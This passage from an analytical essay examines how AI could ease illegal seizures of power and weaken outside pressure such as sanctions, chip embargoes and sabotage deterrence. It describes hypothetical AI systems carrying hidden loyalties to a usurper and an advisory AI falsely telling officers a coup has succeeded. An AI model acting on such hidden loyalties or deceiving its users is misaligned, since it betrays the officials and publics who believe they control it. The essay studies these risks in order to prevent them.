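The claim that AI could reduce the number of people a usurper needs is more convincing, because it does not depend on replacing everyone. Surveillance that once took thousands of officials might take a few dozen. No coup has happened this way, and the report's scenarios are illustrations, so nobody can reliably estimate how likely such a coup is.

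### Fewer people to turn

Suppose a plot needs the cooperation of twenty people, and the threat of sanctions gives each of them a one-in-ten chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one refuses, which would stop the plot, is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88 per cent. If AI reduces the number of people needed to three, that chance falls to about 27 per cent.

Insiders watch each other, as the Soviet commanders did in August 1991, so one refusal can bring on others. This makes it worse for outsiders when a plot needs fewer people, because a plot with three members has fewer people who might start to doubt. AI also removes the people who have to do the shooting, and a commander of obedient machines would never meet a refusal like Major General Xu Qinxian's in 1989.

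The people still needed for a seizure of power might be easier for foreigners to pressure. The senior staff of an AI company are likely to have property, investments or family abroad. They would have more to lose from a travel ban or an asset freeze than Haiti's officers did, and the company would lose foreign customers too. If they were also the only people who could keep the systems running, a few resignations could matter as much as a mutiny. Outsiders would then need to identify and reach them before the seizure of power.

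### No event to condemn

Von Soest and Wahman found that governments punish coups more readily than less dramatic abuses, but AI could make the dramatic stage of a seizure of power short or unnecessary.

Forethought describes how a head of state might use superior AI to win elections, find gaps in the law, prosecute opponents selectively and watch the population. Many of these steps could be lawful, or arguably lawful, on their own. The head of state might eventually close the legislature, but by then few institutions would be able to object. Other governments would have had no obvious day on which to withdraw recognition, as in the 2025 dispute over American democracy.

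An AI system with a hidden loyalty would give outsiders even less to see, because officials might believe they controlled it when it actually answered to somebody else. A foreign intelligence service would have to discover the loyalty inside another country's most closely guarded technology, then persuade its own government to act on evidence it probably could not publish. If the takeover then became open and lasted only hours, sanctions would come even later than they did in Moscow in 1991.

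A more modest use of AI could also weaken outside pressure. Forethought warns that officers who rely on the same advisory system could all be told falsely that a coup has broad support and has already succeeded. During the 1991 Soviet coup attempt, foreign radio stations helped to counter the plotters' version of events. Similar outlets today would have to reach officers who trusted the AI system more.

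### When the senders depend on the target

Access to the sanctioning country's market mattered to Guatemala. With frontier AI, the countries imposing sanctions would often depend on the target instead. A hospital in Germany or a ministry in Kenya that has built its work around an American model needs continued access to it, and the company that runs the model is subject to American law. A government that had taken power illegally in Washington could threaten to cut off any country that imposed sanctions.

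The US government already regulates some data centres abroad. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule on renting advanced American chips remotely. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) reports that overseas data centres serving companies in China, Russia, Iran and Cuba must identify their end users. The rule also adds licensing requirements for chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a high risk of chips being diverted elsewhere. It is meant to stop China from getting around export controls, but someone who seized power in Washington could use the records and licensing powers for other ends.

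How much a cut-off would hurt a country depends on the substitutes available, as with oil and coffee. A country that lost its American AI services could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, and run it on its own computers, where no foreign company could switch it off. The country would lose some quality and probably a lot of convenience. It would also need enough chips, which most countries do not have, and it might come to depend on China for later versions.

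The dependence is partly mutual, because AI companies need revenue to pay for new data centres and some of it comes from customers abroad. But a government that considered its AI essential to staying in power would probably pay for the data centres itself. If AI could eventually run most of an economy, losing foreign trade might also matter less.

### The chip supply chain

The best way left for outsiders to apply pressure is through the equipment that AI runs on. The United States designs most leading AI chips but depends on a few foreign companies to make them. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, which print the tiny patterns on the chips. Two South Korean firms make most of the high-bandwidth memory that feeds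 data to the processors.

| Link in the chain | Main holder | If it withheld supplies from the United States | If it withheld supplies from China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced lithography | ASML (Netherlands) | New factories would stall, and existing ones would work until they lacked parts and servicing | It already does |
| Fabrication | TSMC (Taiwan) | Deliveries of most new AI chips would stop | It mostly does already |
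| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea) | Most new AI chips would lack memory, though the American firm Micron makes some | Controls have restricted it since December 2024 |

Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands could together stop most of the growth in American computing power, but they are badly placed to threaten to do so. Taiwan needs American weapons and perhaps American forces to deter a Chinese invasion, and its chipmaker TSMC earns about three quarters of its revenue from customers in North America. South Korea relies on American troops. The Dutch company ASML's most advanced machines contain light sources built in California, so Washington could answer a Dutch embargo by withholding those parts, which would stop ASML from making the machines for anyone.

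The wider economy would suffer as well. *Supply Chain Interdependence and Geopolitical Vulnerability*, a report by the American think tank RAND, describes an exercise in which US officials and companies considered what would happen to chip supplies if China tried to take Taiwan. It reports that participants found there were generally no good short-term options, and that the advantage lay with whichever countries could best withstand the disruption. A deliberate embargo on the United States would be narrower, but the countries imposing it would still lose their largest customer.

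The United States has the most experience with chip controls, because it has used them against China for four years. Observer Research Foundation's *The Global Microchip Conflict* describes a supply chain in which no country is strong at every stage. American design software and intellectual property, European lithography, Taiwanese fabrication and Japanese materials are all hard to replace. Washington could therefore press the others to join its controls, and often did. The same countries would have to coordinate controls against the United States without the country that usually organises them.

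### What export controls have done to China

American controls on chip exports to China began in October 2022 and have changed several times since. The Trump administration stopped sales of Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to meet the export limits, in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. It later approved the stronger H200, but Chinese customs officials at first blocked the chips, according to reports that TIME cited. In July 2026 an American official told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" so far (AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026)).

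Beijing then let the internet companies ByteDance and Tencent import a limited number of H200 chips, case by case. Most of the chips they were allowed to buy had to stay outside the mainland, according to James (2026), *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the third quarter but had stopped shipping them by mid-November, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

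The effect on hardware has been large. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will make 1.5 million chips with the combined computing power of 880,000 Nvidia H100s. It estimates that Nvidia will make 5.9 million chips, equivalent to 23 million H100s. The total computing power of Huawei's chips would be less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's. Huawei's newest chip has only about half the arithmetic performance of an H100, which first shipped in 2022.

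Even that output depends on foreign parts. A teardown of Huawei's best chip of 2025 found processors made by TSMC and memory from Samsung or SK Hynix. Chinese firms had stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of foreign memory before the controls of December 2024, and Epoch AI expects them to run out in 2026. With Chinese memory alone, Huawei's output could stay at about 1 per cent of Nvidia's until 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as Chinese factories could supply it that year, its output would reach only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's. Without the best lithography machines, Huawei's manufacturing partner can make its chips only about 20 per cent denser in its next process, and TSMC's chips should remain roughly twice as dense through 2030.

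Smuggling has weakened the export controls on AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China by the end of 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of the country's AI computing power. These figures leave out the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, which American rules generally allowed at the time. In November 2026 Singapore and Malaysia confirmed investigations linked to Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China.

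Chinese models are nevertheless only months behind. Janet Egan of the Center for a New American Security told TIME that limited access to advanced chips had been the main constraint on China's AI progress. She is probably right about the scale at which Chinese companies can train and run models. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that three million H200 chips in 2026 would have given China more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. But a government trying to hold power at home would need only enough chips to run good models for its police, censors and army, and China already has those.

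The controls also leave other countries little to add if somebody seized power in Beijing. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to semiconductor supply shocks, so a wider embargo covering ordinary chips would hurt its factories badly. But that would amount to an embargo on Chinese manufacturing as a whole, which would also be costly for the countries imposing it.

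### Why installed chips keep running

Unlike an oil embargo, which starts to drain a country's fuel stocks immediately, a chip embargo prevents a country from adding new chips. Its existing data centres keep working as long as they have electricity, maintenance and spare parts.

A cut-off takes effect especially slowly when most of a country's chips are new. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. Suppose a country's purchases have grown at that rate and every chip lasts exactly five years. On the day of the cut-off, about 61% of its computing power would come from chips bought in the past year, 24% from the year before, and only 15% from older ones. The table sets computing power on that day at 100 and shows how it changes after deliveries stop, compared with a country whose purchases keep growing at the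 same rate.

| Years after the cut-off | Country cut off | Country still buying |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 98 | 250 |
| 2 | 95 | 625 |
| 3 | 85 | 1,563 |
| 4 | 61 | 3,906 |
| 5 | 0 | 9,766 |

The country that is cut off keeps 95 per cent of its computing power for two years, far longer than a usurper needs to take control. But it quickly falls behind the other country, with two fifths of that country's computing power after one year and less than a sixth after two.

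Real chips fail gradually, and owners can keep some going by taking parts from others. The growth in the last rows of the table would also be hard to pay for, since the industry already spends close to $1 trillion a year. The general pattern is still realistic. Stanford HAI put the world's AI computing capacity at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia alone will make more than that in 2026.

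Rulers could also get more out of the chips they already have. Epoch AI notes that most AI computing power does not go to the leading AI companies, so a government short of chips could take them from advertising or online shopping. Better software would let the same chips run stronger models. Cutting off chip supplies after a seizure of power would therefore threaten the new rulers mainly by letting rivals pull ahead. That might worry a president who feared China, but a commander who feared arrest would be more concerned with getting through the coming week.

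### Sabotage by a rival

A rival power might act before the chips wear out. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang proposed a regime they called mutual assured AI malfunction. They expected that no great power would let another build an AI strong enough to dominate it. Each would threaten to disable the other's most dangerous projects, first through covert interference and, in the extreme case, through physical attacks on data centres. Fear of this should persuade each side to hold back. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that such a regime may be the default, even if nobody designs it.

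Applied to a coup, this pressure differs from sanctions. It works without insiders, and the state applying it would be protecting itself, an incentive Clinton lacked in 1993. If a small group in Washington had sole control of an overwhelmingly powerful AI, China and Russia would have strong reasons to stop the group, and so might Europe.

But the rival would care about the AI project, not how its owners came to power, and would make the same threat against an elected president who had the same project. The threat therefore gives nobody a reason to prefer lawful rule, and a president could use it to justify the secrecy and central control that make a seizure of power easier.

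Critics doubt that the threat would work even for its original purpose. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argue in the RAND paper *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that a state that stopped its project to avoid an attack would lose much the same thing as if it had been attacked, so it might as well carry on. Mazarr adds in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. He sees no clear threshold for attacking, and expects progress to come in many uneven steps. Because each side would be guessing about the other's progress, he and his colleagues fear "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, in AI Frontiers, likewise stresses how little rivals can see of each other's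 work.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply that the danger comes from the race itself and would exist without their proposal. They name one activity worth deterring, a large fleet of AI systems designing its successors with no people involved, and say that rivals would have months or years to respond under most projections. They argue that deterrence can also work without an exact line, since no state has tested how the United States would respond to a cyberattack on its power grid. They recommend talks, inspections and gradual warnings to make each side's intentions clearer.

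There is a good case that fear of sabotage will exist anyway, but a coup would make it much harder to manage. Inspections and warnings work only if someone on the other side can answer for the AI programme. In the first days of a disputed takeover, a rival might not know who controlled the AI, and any attack on a data centre would hit a nuclear power whose chain of command was already in doubt. When China wanted reassurance during the American transition of 2020–21, General Milley could call General Li about missiles and troops. No comparable channel for AI is known to exist, and creating one would be among the easiest precautions to take.

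Mazarr instead proposes that both countries promise not to attack each other's AI programmes and make their own harder to destroy by dispersing, hiding and defending them. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) similarly emphasises resilience. These measures would probably lower the risk of war, but they would also protect a usurper's data centres, including from domestic opponents who might otherwise cut off their electricity.

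### Safeguards and promises made in advance

If outside pressure weakens once a small group controls powerful AI, the best time to prevent a coup is before then, and people inside the country are best placed to do it. Forethought recommends training AI systems to follow the law and to refuse to help with a coup, checking them for hidden loyalties, and buying military AI from several independent suppliers. No single person should control enough military AI to seize power. Companies should share their strongest capabilities with auditors, legislators and other parts of government, so that a plotter has no monopoly on them.

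A determined president could cancel some of these rules, but Davidson and his co-authors argue that many usurpers are opportunists who act only when they see an easy chance, and that a rule is harder to remove once several powerful groups benefit from it. The midterm elections gave Congress a new majority, which could write such rules into law with the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

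The proposed safeguards are meant for democracies, and China is a harder case. Xi Jinping has removed many of his generals and might welcome an AI army that obeyed only him, but he would also have reason to fear whoever trained it, as Mao's heirs feared whoever commanded the guards. Splitting control between several suppliers and commanders could appeal to a leader worried about plots, but it would protect him and the party, not the public. Foreign governments could do little more than agree on specific limits with Beijing. In November 2024, Xi and President Biden set a small precedent by agreeing that people should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons.

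Promises made in advance could help allies organise an embargo on Washington. In the earlier example, a joint embargo would gain each of twenty allies an expected 2 per cent of GDP at a cost of 1 per cent, but each did better by staying out. Each ally could instead promise to join only if all the others do. An ally that refused would then stop the whole embargo and lose the expected 2 per cent to save 1 per cent, so it would do better to join. But Washington could then stop the embargo by buying off a single ally.

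Such a promise also needs a trigger that a gradual takeover would set off. "A coup" is too vague, for the same reasons that people disagreed about 2021 and 2025. It would be easier to agree on whether a president had cancelled a national election, closed Congress or defied a final court ruling. Allies could add earlier signs, such as ending independent checks on military AI or putting all of it under one office. A promise to respond to these signs would carry less risk than an embargo after a seizure of power, because the penalty could start small and the president could still reverse course without going to prison.

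Allies can also help in ways other than imposing penalties. Britain's AI Security Institute already tests leading American models before release and could also check them for hidden loyalties. Governments that buy American weapons have their own reason to inspect the AI inside them. Engineers and officers who see something wrong may also be more willing to speak to a trusted ally.

The chip suppliers also have more influence before a seizure of power than after it. In the example above, 85 per cent of the computing power a growing country would have in two years comes from chips it has not yet received. Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands could ask for independent audits as a condition of delivering them. Because the United States protects them, they would have to ask together, and probably while an elected government in Washington was willing to agree.
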